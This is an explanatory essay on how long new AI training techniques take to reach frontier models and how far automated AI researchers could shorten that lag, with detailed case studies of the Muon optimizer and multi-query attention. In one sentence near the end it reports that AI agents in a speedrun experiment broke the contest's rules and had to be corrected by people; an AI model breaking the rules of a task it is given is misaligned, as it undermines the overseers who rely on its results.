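# Which delays in adopting new AI techniques could automated researchers shorten?

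## The six delays between a new technique and a frontier model

The adoption lag of an AI technique is the time from its first public description to its use in a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The lag can last months or years, even when the technique works and its description is free to read. AI systems may shorten it, because they have begun to do AI research. They already write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). An automated AI researcher, a system that does the work of a human AI researcher, could work faster than a person and run in many copies. How much time it would save depends on how much of the lag is spent on human labour, computation or waiting.

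### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set the parameters in two broad phases. In pretraining, the longer phase, the model works through trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Post-training is shorter and shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an inventory of more than sixty tasks in frontier research, describes this two-phase picture as a simplification.

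Experiments come before either phase. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the experiments behind SmolLM3, the company's openly released model with three billion parameters (small by frontier standards). The team starts from a baseline, a design that already works. It changes one thing, trains either a smaller model or the full-size one for a short time, and compares the results with the baseline. If the change helps, it becomes part of the baseline for the next test. Larger developers also start from baselines: Meta built Llama 3 on Llama 2, and Kimi K2 began with the architecture of DeepSeek-V3.

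A new technique can enter a model's development at several points. A new network layout or optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) normally has to be in place when pretraining starts. A new post-training method can be applied to an existing model, so developers have more frequent opportunities to adopt one.

Developers often measure a technique's value as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it reduces the computing power (compute) needed for a given result. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a multiplier of 2, which lets a developer get for $5 million the coding ability that used to cost $10 million. According to the essay, frontier companies frequently find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find ones of about 2, and occasionally find one of about 10.

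### The six delays

The lag has six parts: awareness, reimplementation, integration engineering, small-scale validation, at-scale verification and institutional risk aversion. The last includes waiting for a training run that can include the technique.

Awareness is the delay until a developer knows of a technique and sees that it is worth trying. A researcher might read through a month's new papers and pick two to test. Choosing is harder than finding the papers, because most published improvements will do little for any particular model, and researchers can rarely tell from a paper alone whether its technique will help theirs.

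The next delay is reimplementation, which means writing working code for the technique from its published description. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* and found that ideas take up little of a project's time compared with coding and debugging. One researcher had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a way for a model to look at only part of the preceding text, though another put the same kind of task at "hours or days in a multi-month project". If an AI agent codes a method and reports that it failed, the researcher still has to find out whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.

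Integration engineering is the job of making a new technique run correctly and efficiently in a company's training system, and later in the system that serves the model to users. Code that works on its own may be useless inside the training system. For example, an engineer might have to split a new kind of network layer across thousands of chips without slowing them down. Training systems are also large. Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, has about 93,000 lines of code in its core, by a count that Hugging Face reproduces, and Hugging Face's own smaller framework has 15,000. These systems also change between models. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from OpenAI's discussion of that model's training run, quotes staff saying that they could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same software as GPT-4, because the run needed more chips than any one cluster had.

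Small-scale validation tests the technique on models far smaller than the one it is meant for, or on far less data. Hugging Face's team wanted to replace the standard attention mechanism in *SmolLM3* with grouped-query attention, which needs less memory when the model generates text. It trained three-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and found that grouped-query attention performed as well as the standard mechanism. The final model was trained on 11 trillion tokens, so each test run used under one per cent as much data.

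Such tests can mislead, so developers also do at-scale verification, which means checking that a technique still works at or near the size of the intended model. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, is quoted in an Epoch AI essay on software progress as describing many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Testing only small models can also lead developers to badly undervalue a technique. The same essay reports an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one level of training compute and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that level. Before the main training run for GPT-4.5, OpenAI carried out what its staff called "very large de-risking runs".

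Institutional risk aversion is an organisation's reluctance to put an unproven technique into an expensive run, even when tests look good. The people responsible for the run have to decide whether to stake it on a promising result. A made-up example shows why they might decline. Suppose a run costs $100 million, and a technique with a multiplier of 1.2 would produce the same model for $83 million. If the technique ruins the run, the developer has to spend another $100 million starting again with the old recipe. The gamble breaks even at a failure risk of about one in six, not counting the lost months. With a multiplier of 2, it breaks even at one in two. Techniques with small multipliers, the common kind, therefore need strong evidence that they won't ruin a run.

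This sixth delay continues after a developer decides to adopt a technique, because the technique can enter only when a new run starts. The length of that wait depends on run cadence, or how often the developer starts a major training run that new techniques can enter. Some teams train a model every year and others every quarter, and Hugging Face regards this difference as one of the main things that separate good teams from the rest, since teams also learn from each run. If a technique becomes ready at a random time, the average wait is half the interval between runs, which is six months for the yearly team and about six weeks for the quarterly one. Long runs make it harder to start new ones often. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the training time of frontier models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

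### Techniques from outside and from inside

All six delays apply to a technique that somebody else has published. A technique found inside the company skips some of them. Its inventors already know about it, so the awareness delay is only the time it takes to persuade colleagues. They also have working code, probably written for the company's own systems. The company still has to test the technique at scale, decide whether to use it and wait for a training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lays out the steps for the company's own improvements, from design to a core training run, and includes no step for finding or rebuilding other people's work.

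Adoption lags are hard to measure because frontier companies do not usually announce which techniques they use, and a company may have found a technique before anyone published it. When DeepSeek described its efficiency innovations, Amodei expected American and Chinese labs to apply them soon, "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them". If a company had already discovered them, its adoption lag would be zero or even negative. Outsiders can date the lags mostly for developers who publish their methods.

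### What automated researchers would change

Automation could change how fast each researcher thinks, how many researchers there are, and how good their judgement is. Each of these changes would affect the lag differently.

Working faster shortens any stretch of pure thinking, reading or coding, even when every step depends on the one before. Adding more researchers helps only where the work can be divided. A hundred agents can read a hundred papers in the time one agent takes to read one, but they can't find a bug a hundred times sooner if each clue only makes sense in light of the previous one. Software engineers know a version of this as Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late project adds communication faster than it adds work. Still, Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once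 AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs.

The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses a robot factory to explain why there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test each improvement, and doubling productivity probably takes several rounds. Better tools for dividing up the work would raise the limit, and AI agents may be far easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their logs. Trammell expects a large one-time jump from this, but the limit stays finite at any given moment.

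Automated researchers cannot shorten a computation that is already running, however fast or numerous they are. Each step of training starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but Trammell argues that shortening any single experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. *Five Fatal Assumptions*, a 2026 paper on planning AI projects, states that "compute cycles do not compress with headcount". A larger workforce might even lengthen the queue for chips if every new researcher brings new experiments and the number of chips stays the same.

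Better judgement also saves machine time, by reducing the computation needed to answer a question. A researcher with good judgement picks the experiment that will settle the question, runs it at the smallest size that is still informative, and stops it once the answer is clear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) names this kind of judgement as an area where people have the advantage over AI for now. Adding more researchers may not make up for weaker judgement. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that even a vast population of mediocre researchers could not replace one genius.

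Researchers disagree about how much time better choices of experiment could save. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. One interviewee thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits any improvement. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case choosing better would help enormously. Their guesses for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times faster, far below the 900-fold increase in labour, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. That gap is more interesting than the exact guesses, which are thin evidence because they come from only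 five people in the interviewers' own networks.

### The arithmetic of a shorter lag

Some simple accounting explains the gap. Divide each stage of adoption into labour time, machine time and waiting time, and let automation speed up only the labour:

new total = sum over stages of (labour time ÷ speed-up + machine time + waiting time)

A hypothetical technique needs 52 weeks to reach a frontier model. Half of its small-scale validation is labour and half is machine time. At-scale verification is all machine time. The last 16 weeks cover both the company's hesitation to adopt the technique and the wait for a training run.

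| Stage | Weeks now | Labour 10 times faster | Labour instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reimplementation | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Integration engineering | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Small-scale validation | 6 | 3.3 | 3 |
| At-scale verification | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Institutional risk aversion (decision and waiting) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 52 | 31.3 | 29 |

If researchers worked ten times faster, the lag would fall to about 31 weeks and adoption would be 1.7 times faster. Infinitely fast researchers would save only a little over two weeks more, which would bring the lag to 29 weeks and make adoption 1.8 times faster. Nearly all the available gain comes from the first tenfold speed-up.

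This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first applied to programs running on many processors. If a share *f* of the total time becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*) times faster, and never more than 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). In the invented case, labour takes 23 of the 52 weeks, so *f* is 0.44 and the ceiling is 1.8. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which a fifth of the work becomes 20 times faster but the whole becomes only 1.235 times faster. Anthropic ran into this effect when its AI systems produced more code and human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

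The law limits how soon one technique can arrive much more than it limits how many can arrive together. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) offers Gustafson's law as the counterpoint, since extra workers can take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing a fixed problem sooner. A company with abundant automated researchers might still need 29 weeks for each technique but include twenty in a run instead of five, provided it has enough chips to test them all.

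The sum also assumes that the stages follow one another, but in real projects they overlap. Engineers can start integrating a technique while colleagues are still testing it on small models. If those two stages run side by side, only the longer one counts, and the lag in the invented example is 46 weeks. Tenfold labour then shortens it to 30.5 weeks, so an organisation that already overlaps these stages speeds up by 1.5 times instead of 1.7.

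Because training runs start at intervals, faster research shortens the lag only if the technique is ready in time for an earlier run. Suppose the 16 weeks of decision and waiting are all spent waiting for the next run, and runs start every 26 weeks. At today's pace, the technique is ready in week 36 and enters the run that starts in week 52. With ten times the labour, it is ready in week 15 and enters the run that starts in week 26, which halves the lag. If runs start only once a year, the technique still enters in week 52 despite the faster research.

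The example's weakest assumption is that at-scale verification and the final decision involve no human work that automation could shorten. OpenAI's engineers spent part of the GPT-4.5 run looking for a bug that caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand steps, and automation might have shortened that search. If people's debugging fills 4 of the 10 weeks of verification, and gathering evidence for the decision fills 6 of the final 16, the minimum time drops from 29 weeks to 19 and the maximum speedup rises from 1.8 times to 2.7 times. The true split would have to be measured. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far time-intensive processes such as training runs would hold back automated research, so the next best evidence is the histories of particular techniques.

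## The Muon optimizer: from a speed contest to a trillion-parameter model

The researcher Keller Jordan first described the Muon optimizer publicly on 4 October 2024. By mid-July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a modified version of Muon. Jordan and Moonshot published their work during those nine months, so outsiders can date many of the steps and make reasonable guesses about the rest.

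### How Muon works

After each batch of training text, the training software calculates a gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each parameter rose slightly. The simplest optimizer moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Many optimizers add momentum, a running total of recent gradients, which reduces the effect of noise in any one batch.

Adam and its variant AdamW also track how large each parameter's gradients usually are. They divide each parameter's update by that size, so parameters with tiny gradients still move. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step. For about a decade these two were the usual choice for training large AI systems, according to *On MUON optimization* (2026).

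Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. AdamW treats each parameter separately, whereas Muon works on a whole matrix at once. Jordan and his collaborators noticed that a few directions dominated the updates older optimizers made to these matrices. They suspected that the neglected directions also mattered for learning, so Muon gives every direction about the same weight.

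Each Muon step has three parts. W is the matrix, G its gradient, M the momentum matrix, μ the share of old momentum that carries over (usually 0.95) and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step:

M ← μM + G

O ← NewtonSchulz(M)

W ← W − ηO

The middle line orthogonalises M. Any matrix factors into UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ lists how strongly the matrix stretches each direction. Orthogonalising sets all those strengths to 1, which leaves UVᵀ. Finding the factors exactly would take too long at every step, so Muon approximates the answer with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It divides M by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to get X, then repeats this line five times:

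X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Suppose M is a two-by-two matrix with 2.4 and 0.7 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing M by its overall size, 2.5, gives X starting values of 0.96 and 0.28. The iteration acts on each number separately, producing 0.74 and 0.86 after one round and 0.75 and 0.84 after five. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain momentum would move W by 0.24 in the first direction and 0.07 in the second, while Muon would move it by 0.075 and 0.084. An exact calculation would have given 1 for both numbers, but Jordan's group found that errors of up to about 0.3 did not harm training.

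Muon applies only to the matrices inside the network. AdamW still handles everything else, including the input and output layers.

### The speed contest

By 2024, researchers had published many optimizers that beat AdamW in their own experiments, but developers had adopted almost none of them. Jordan blamed poor baselines, since a new method looks good against a poorly tuned AdamW. Companies could easily find these papers but had little reason to believe any one of them.

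Jordan's answer was a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its validation loss (its error on unseen text) falls to 3.28. That target comes from Andrej Karpathy's earlier reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, according to *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's public code and list of records. Karpathy's version took the equivalent of 45 minutes, and entrants had cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025, according to Larry Dial's *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

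Muon set a record on 15 October 2024, when it made training 1.35 times as fast. Each Muon step takes longer than an AdamW step, so later entrants could have beaten the record by switching back to AdamW if they could tune it to learn as much per step. Seven researchers set the next twelve records, all with Muon.

The contest model has only about 124 million parameters. In a larger trial on eight H100s, a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched GPT-2 XL's performance after 10 hours of training with Muon, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW. Jordan did not know whether Muon would still work with more than 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, whether engineers could spread the Newton–Schulz iteration across a large cluster, or whether Muon would help outside pretraining.

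### What Moonshot changed

Moonshot took up these questions within months. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that Muon's advantage faded as they trained larger models on more text. When they trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, the original Muon learned faster than AdamW at first, but some of the model's weights kept growing, to sizes that the 16-bit number format used in training represents poorly. Adding AdamW's weight decay stopped the growth, and Muon finished with a lower error than the original version or AdamW.

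They also had to correct the size of Muon's updates. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical entry of an orthogonalised update is 1 ÷ √max(A, B), so large matrices move too little and small ones too much. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B). In a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096, for example, a typical entry rises from 0.016 to 0.2. With weight decay of strength λ, the last line of the algorithm becomes:

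W ← W − η(0.2 √max(A, B) O + λW)

AdamW's updates are usually between 0.2 and 0.4 in size. Matching Muon's updates to that size let the team reuse the learning rate and weight decay it had already tuned for AdamW. That probably avoided a good deal of testing, because a new optimizer otherwise needs its own search for good settings.

Integrating Muon into large training systems was harder. To save memory, these systems split the optimizer's stored numbers across many chips. This suits AdamW, which can update each parameter separately, but Newton–Schulz needs the entire matrix. In Moonshot's version, called Distributed Muon, each chip gathers the missing pieces of a matrix, orthogonalises it, keeps its own part of the result and discards the rest. Liu and colleagues calculated that this needs at most 1.25 times the communication of AdamW. Muon also stores one running total per parameter, while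 AdamW stores two.

To compare Muon with AdamW, the team searched for the best AdamW settings and then trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon needed about 52 per cent of AdamW's compute to reach the same error, a compute multiplier of about 1.9. In the fitted curves, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.052 with Muon and −0.054 with AdamW, so if the curves hold, Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. The difference between the exponents is too small to support a forecast, but it gave developers a reason to test larger models.

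Moonshot's own larger test was Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model that has 16 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens and trained a matching model with AdamW for comparison. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonlight scored 37.2 on the programming test HumanEval against the AdamW model's 29.3, and 19.8 against 16.1 on the mathematics test MATH. The two scored almost the same on the general-knowledge test MMLU, at 60.4 and 60.2, and the AdamW model scored higher on the reasoning test BBH.

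### The fault that appeared in larger models

Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, with about 32 billion active for each token, and Moonshot AI trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That took roughly thirty to forty times as much compute as Moonlight. In *Kimi K2*, the announcement that accompanied the release, the company described exploding attention logits as a "persistent challenge" it met while scaling up.

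In attention, a model relates each token to earlier ones. It computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier token, multiplies the two to get a score, or logit, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. A gap of ten points between two scores gives the higher-scoring token more than 20,000 times the weight of the other. The technical report *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test model with 53 billion parameters whose largest scores quickly passed 1,000 when it was trained with Muon. Scores that large usually make the training error jump and sometimes ruin the run.

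The team saw the problem less often with AdamW. It hypothesizes that Muon is more likely to reinforce a direction that a matrix already stretches strongly, because Muon pushes every direction equally. The score depends on the product of the query matrix and the key matrix, so growth in one compounds growth in the other.

Two remedies already existed. One caps the attention scores after the model calculates them, but the underlying queries and keys can still grow. The other rescales the queries and keys themselves. This requires the full set of keys, which K2's memory-saving form of attention never builds when generating text.

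Moonshot therefore wrote QK-Clip, which shrinks the matrices that produce the queries and keys. After each Muon step, QK-Clip looks up the largest score, S, in each attention head, one of the many units that match queries to keys in parallel. If S is above a limit τ, QK-Clip multiplies both of that head's matrices by √(τ ÷ S). K2 used a limit of 100. If a head's largest score were 400, QK-Clip would halve both matrices, and the same text would then give a score of 100. K2's heads share part of their keys, so QK-Clip leaves the shared part unchanged and applies the whole correction to the matching part of the queries. MuonClip is Moonshot's name for Muon with QK-Clip and the earlier changes.

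The team first tested clipping on a model with 3 billion parameters, using a much stricter limit of 30, and found that it barely changed the error. In K2, 12.7 per cent of heads triggered QK-Clip at least once in the first 70,000 of about 230,000 training steps, and none did afterwards. The error curve had no spikes throughout the run.

K2's run is good evidence that the modified Muon is stable at a trillion parameters. It doesn't show how much compute Muon saved, because there is no AdamW run of the same size to compare it with. The best later comparison is *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), which tested Muon and AdamW on a 30-billion-parameter model over 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter model over 1 trillion. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size, and it kept improving with larger batches while AdamW did not. The largest of these runs used only about a sixtieth of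 K2's compute.

Moonshot also used Muon for K2's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settled Jordan's question about later training. Muon helps in those stages mainly when the model was also pretrained with it. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned another company's model, Qwen2.5-7B, with both optimizers and found no advantage for Muon.

### Making Muon cheaper to run

Work on integrating Muon into training systems continued after the first successful runs. Jordan had estimated that Muon would add only about 0.5 per cent to the computation of a run like that of Llama 3, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. *Dion* (2025), a paper on a rival optimizer, objected that this estimate assumes no chip repeats another's work. Meta's recipe splits each matrix over 8 × 128 = 1,024 chips. If every chip orthogonalised the same full matrix, Muon would add about five times the computation of the rest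 of training. That is a worst case, but it shows how an algorithm that needs little extra computation in theory can need too much in a particular system.

One solution is to give each chip whole layers, as NVIDIA did when it added Muon to its Megatron training framework. It assigned the layers to the chips in turn. The layers differ in size, so some chips finish early and sit idle. In the first release, chips also sat idle while updated parameters were transferred between them. NVIDIA planned to overlap that transfer with the next batch's computation.

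Other engineers reduced the computation the iteration needs, which grows with the cube of a matrix's width. *Gram Newton-Schulz* uses the fact that each round only multiplies X by combinations of XXᵀ, known as its Gram matrix. When X is much wider than it is tall, XXᵀ is far smaller than X, so a program can do the repeated work on the smaller matrix and multiply the result by X at the end. PyTorch, the software library that most AI researchers use, now includes Muon, with a choice between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's. A developer starting today can skip much of the work that Moonshot did in the winter of 2024–25.

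The Chinese developer Z.ai also used Muon for GLM-4.5, released in the same month as K2, and then for GLM-5. DeepSeek took longer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which appeared about twenty months after Jordan's first description of Muon, describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model trained with Muon on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek handled the attention problem by normalising queries and keys, which its own form of attention allows, so it didn't need QK-Clip. The report presents V4's design as changes to DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, so DeepSeek may have spent much of the twenty months waiting for its next pretraining run.

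### Where the nine months went

Liu and colleagues posted their paper on 24 February 2025, about 20 weeks after Muon became public. By 17 July, another 20 weeks later, K2 was out and ranked fifth among all models on LMSYS Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. Bai and colleagues posted K2's technical report on 28 July.

The 40 weeks include K2's own training, whereas the lag in the previous section's invented example ended when training started. A comparable figure for K2 therefore requires an estimate of when Moonshot started training it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so K2 needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If Moonshot used 2,048 of its Nvidia H800 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed, pretraining took about six weeks. If post-training took another month, training started around the beginning of May 2025, some 30 weeks after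 Jordan's post. The number of chips and the month of post-training are guesses, so this estimate could easily be several weeks off.

| Delay | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Muon was public on 4 October 2024 and set a record on 15 October | Moonshot noticed it within weeks, or two to three months at most |
| Reimplementation | Jordan published working code | Days |
| Integration engineering | Distributed Muon existed by 24 February 2025 | Several weeks, overlapping with the tests |
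| Small-scale validation | Five model sizes and the weight-decay tests, complete by 24 February | Several weeks, mostly of people's time |
| At-scale verification | Moonlight complete by 24 February; attention fault found and fixed before K2's run | Two or three months in all, in two separate stretches |
| Institutional risk aversion | K2 public by 17 July | A few weeks at most between the fix and the start of the run |

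Moonshot can't have hesitated for long, because it trained its largest model with an optimizer that had been public for about seven months, and had to fix it along the way. A multiplier near 2 probably helped by justifying a larger risk. Moonshot also had a particular reason to want an optimizer that helps a model learn more from each token, since Bai and colleagues argue that good human-written text is running short.

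### What faster researchers could have saved

Automated researchers would have saved almost no time on reimplementing Muon, because anyone could download the code. They could have saved more on awareness and integration. An agent that read every new speedrun record could have picked out Muon in October, and Distributed Muon was a well-defined programming task, which more or faster engineers can finish sooner.

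The small tests also needed little machine time. By the same six-operations rule, the largest model in Moonshot's five-size comparison would take about 30 hours on eight H800s. The others would take less, and the team could run them all side by side. So most of the weeks spent on this stage probably went to choosing experiments, fixing code and interpreting results. Moonlight's full run would take around nine days on 256 chips.

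If machine time filled 4 of the first 20 weeks and half of the next 10, making people's work ten times faster would have shortened the first period to about 6 weeks and the second to about 5 or 6. The lag up to the start of K2's run would have fallen from about 30 weeks to about 11, a speed-up of 2.7 times. This assumes that Moonshot would have had K2's data, chips and other design changes ready that much sooner. Otherwise, a faster Muon team would only have waited longer for the run.

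AI systems can already do some of this work. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 unaided attempts by 18 AI models at a version of the contest. In this version, entrants can improve only the optimizer, and the score is the number of training steps instead of minutes. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached the target in 3,010 steps after a day of work and in 2,726 after almost nine days. In the company's earlier experiment, people stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but also to correct agents that broke the rules or fixated on a single method.

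However, more work on the contest would not have uncovered the faults that Moonshot met. Ordinary weight decay did more harm than good at the contest's scale, so even a thousand agents testing it there would have rejected the change that larger models needed. By mid-2025 the contest's model also normalised its queries and keys, which would have hidden the attention problem. Someone had to train a 53-billion-parameter model to see attention scores explode under Muon. Two remedies for large attention scores already existed, so a researcher with good judgement might have watched for the problem from the start, but would still have needed a large run to learn whether the remedies worked. Researchers were still finding side effects two years after Muon appeared. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports one of them.

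### How typical Muon is

*On MUON optimization* reports that Muon and its variants are heavily overrepresented among the most capable models whose optimizer is public. This excludes developers who keep their optimizers secret, including most of the leading companies. One of them may have trained a frontier model with Muon before July 2025, which would make the true lag shorter than K2's dates suggest. Another may have tried Muon and gone back to AdamW.

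Muon was probably adopted faster than most techniques. It came with working code and a large gain, and it had been tested in a public contest, which dealt with the usual objection that the baselines were badly tuned. The first big adopter also published the fixes it made. Many optimizers that beat AdamW in published results were never used in a large model. They have no adoption lag to measure, so averages that include only adopted techniques will underestimate the delay.

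The nine-month lag also depends on which version of the technique we count from. David Carlson and colleagues were orthogonalising gradients in 2015, without momentum and with a slower calculation. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried a method closer to Muon in 2022, but it performed worse than well-tuned plain momentum. Jordan's version applied momentum before orthogonalising and used Newton–Schulz to make the orthogonalisation fast. If we count from the general idea instead of Jordan's version, the lag was about ten years, but for most of that time nobody had a version worth adopting.

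## Multi-query attention: why a published method waited years for wide use

Multi-query attention lets a language model write text faster and with much less memory. Noam Shazeer of Google introduced it in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (November 2019). Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that used it, came out 29 months later, in April 2022. Meta did not adopt a variant until July 2023. Developers may not have known about the method, or they may have seen little reason to use it. An AI system that reads every paper would solve only the first problem.

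### What the method saves

Each earlier token has a key, which attention matches against the current query, and a value, a list of numbers that carries the token's content. The model adds up these values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. In the standard design, multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values.

A model generates text one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the software keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache. The first 2 in this formula counts keys and values separately:

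cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per key × bytes per number × tokens

The eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 layers with 32 query heads each, according to *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025). Each key or value has 128 numbers, normally stored in two bytes each. Storing one token's keys and values would take 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes if every query head had its own set. It would take 16,384 bytes if all the heads in a layer shared one set, though Llama 3 uses eight sets per layer.

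| Key-value heads | One token | One conversation of 8,192 tokens | 32 such conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (multi-head) | 524 KB | 4.3 GB | 137 GB |
| 8 (as in Llama 3) | 131 KB | 1.1 GB | 34 GB |
| 1 (multi-query) | 16 KB | 0.13 GB | 4.3 GB |

The model's parameters take up about 16 GB, so the standard cache for 32 long conversations would be more than eight times the size of the model. The cache would also slow the model down, because the chips have to load all of it from memory for every new token. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) gives a cache size of 3 terabytes for a model with over 500 billion parameters and multi-head attention, processing 512 texts of 2,048 tokens. While the chips load that cache, their processing cores are almost idle.

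In multi-query attention, each head keeps its own queries but all heads share one set of keys and values. Shazeer tested this on a translation model with 211 million parameters, which took about two hours to train. The time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, and the model's score on a standard measure of translation quality fell from 26.7 to 26.5. Training time barely changed, from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds per token, because during training a model processes all the tokens of a text at once and can use each key and value many times after loading it.

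### The route to wide use

Pope and colleagues found that multi-query attention let PaLM handle contexts up to 32 times as long, given the right division of work between chips. But when Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (*GQA*, 2023) trained several versions of Google's T5-Large with the method, the training error often spiked, and the finished models broke down as soon as the team fine-tuned them on long texts.

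Grouped-query attention reduces the quality loss from multi-query attention by dividing the query heads into groups and giving each group its own keys and values. On T5-XXL, multi-head attention took 1.51 seconds per sample and averaged 47.2 on a set of language tasks, while multi-query attention took 0.24 seconds and averaged 46.6. Grouped-query attention with eight groups took 0.28 seconds and averaged 47.1, keeping nearly all of the speedup with little loss in quality.

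Ainslie and colleagues also found a way to convert finished models. They averaged the existing keys and values within each group, then continued pretraining for 5 per cent of the original steps. For T5-XXL this took about 600 chip-days on Google's TPUv3 chips. A developer with a finished model could adopt the method without waiting for its next pretraining run.

Meta released Llama 2 eight weeks after the grouped-query paper appeared. *Llama 2* (2023) reports Meta's own tests, in which grouped-query attention did about as well as multi-head attention on most tasks and better on average than multi-query attention. Meta used grouped-query attention, with eight sets of keys and values, in the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models. Pretraining models of that size takes weeks or months, so Meta had probably settled on the design before Google published the paper.

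Grouped-query attention then became the usual choice. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) describes it as widely adopted and excludes multi-query attention from its analysis because of the loss in accuracy. *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024) notes that Mistral 7B combines grouped-query attention with a sliding window, which limits each token to recent text. DeepSeek-V3 instead uses latent attention, which stores a compressed record from which the model can recover the keys and values. Other developers have turned to sparse or linear attention, which further reduce the computing resources needed for long texts.

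### Did developers not know, or not need it?

Not knowing about the method can't explain the wait at Google, because Shazeer worked there and co-wrote the PaLM paper. It probably doesn't explain much of the wait elsewhere either. Meta released its first Llama model with multi-head attention in February 2023, ten months after PaLM, which was too well known for Meta's researchers to have missed.

Weak demand explains more of the delay. A smaller cache saves money only for companies that generate a lot of text, and few people used large language models in 2019. Shazeer's method cut a cost twelvefold, but that cost was already small for most developers, and the method slightly reduced quality. FlashAttention, which computes attention with less memory traffic, spread faster because it also sped up training and left the model's results essentially unchanged.

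The need for a smaller cache grew mainly because conversations became longer and companies served more of them at once. Larger models did not by themselves increase the need. Ainslie and colleagues point out that the cache grows in proportion to a model's width, while the number of parameters grows with the square of the width. All else equal, the cache therefore accounts for a smaller share of the cost of running a larger model. Meta used grouped-query attention even in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, though it had not used it in the Llama 2 model of about that size.

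### Do the best techniques need large experiments?

Henry Josephson, then a research manager at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, gives a different account in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). Josephson argues that researchers could not see the value of multi-query attention in small models. If the most valuable techniques are like this, automated researchers will need a lot of compute to find them.

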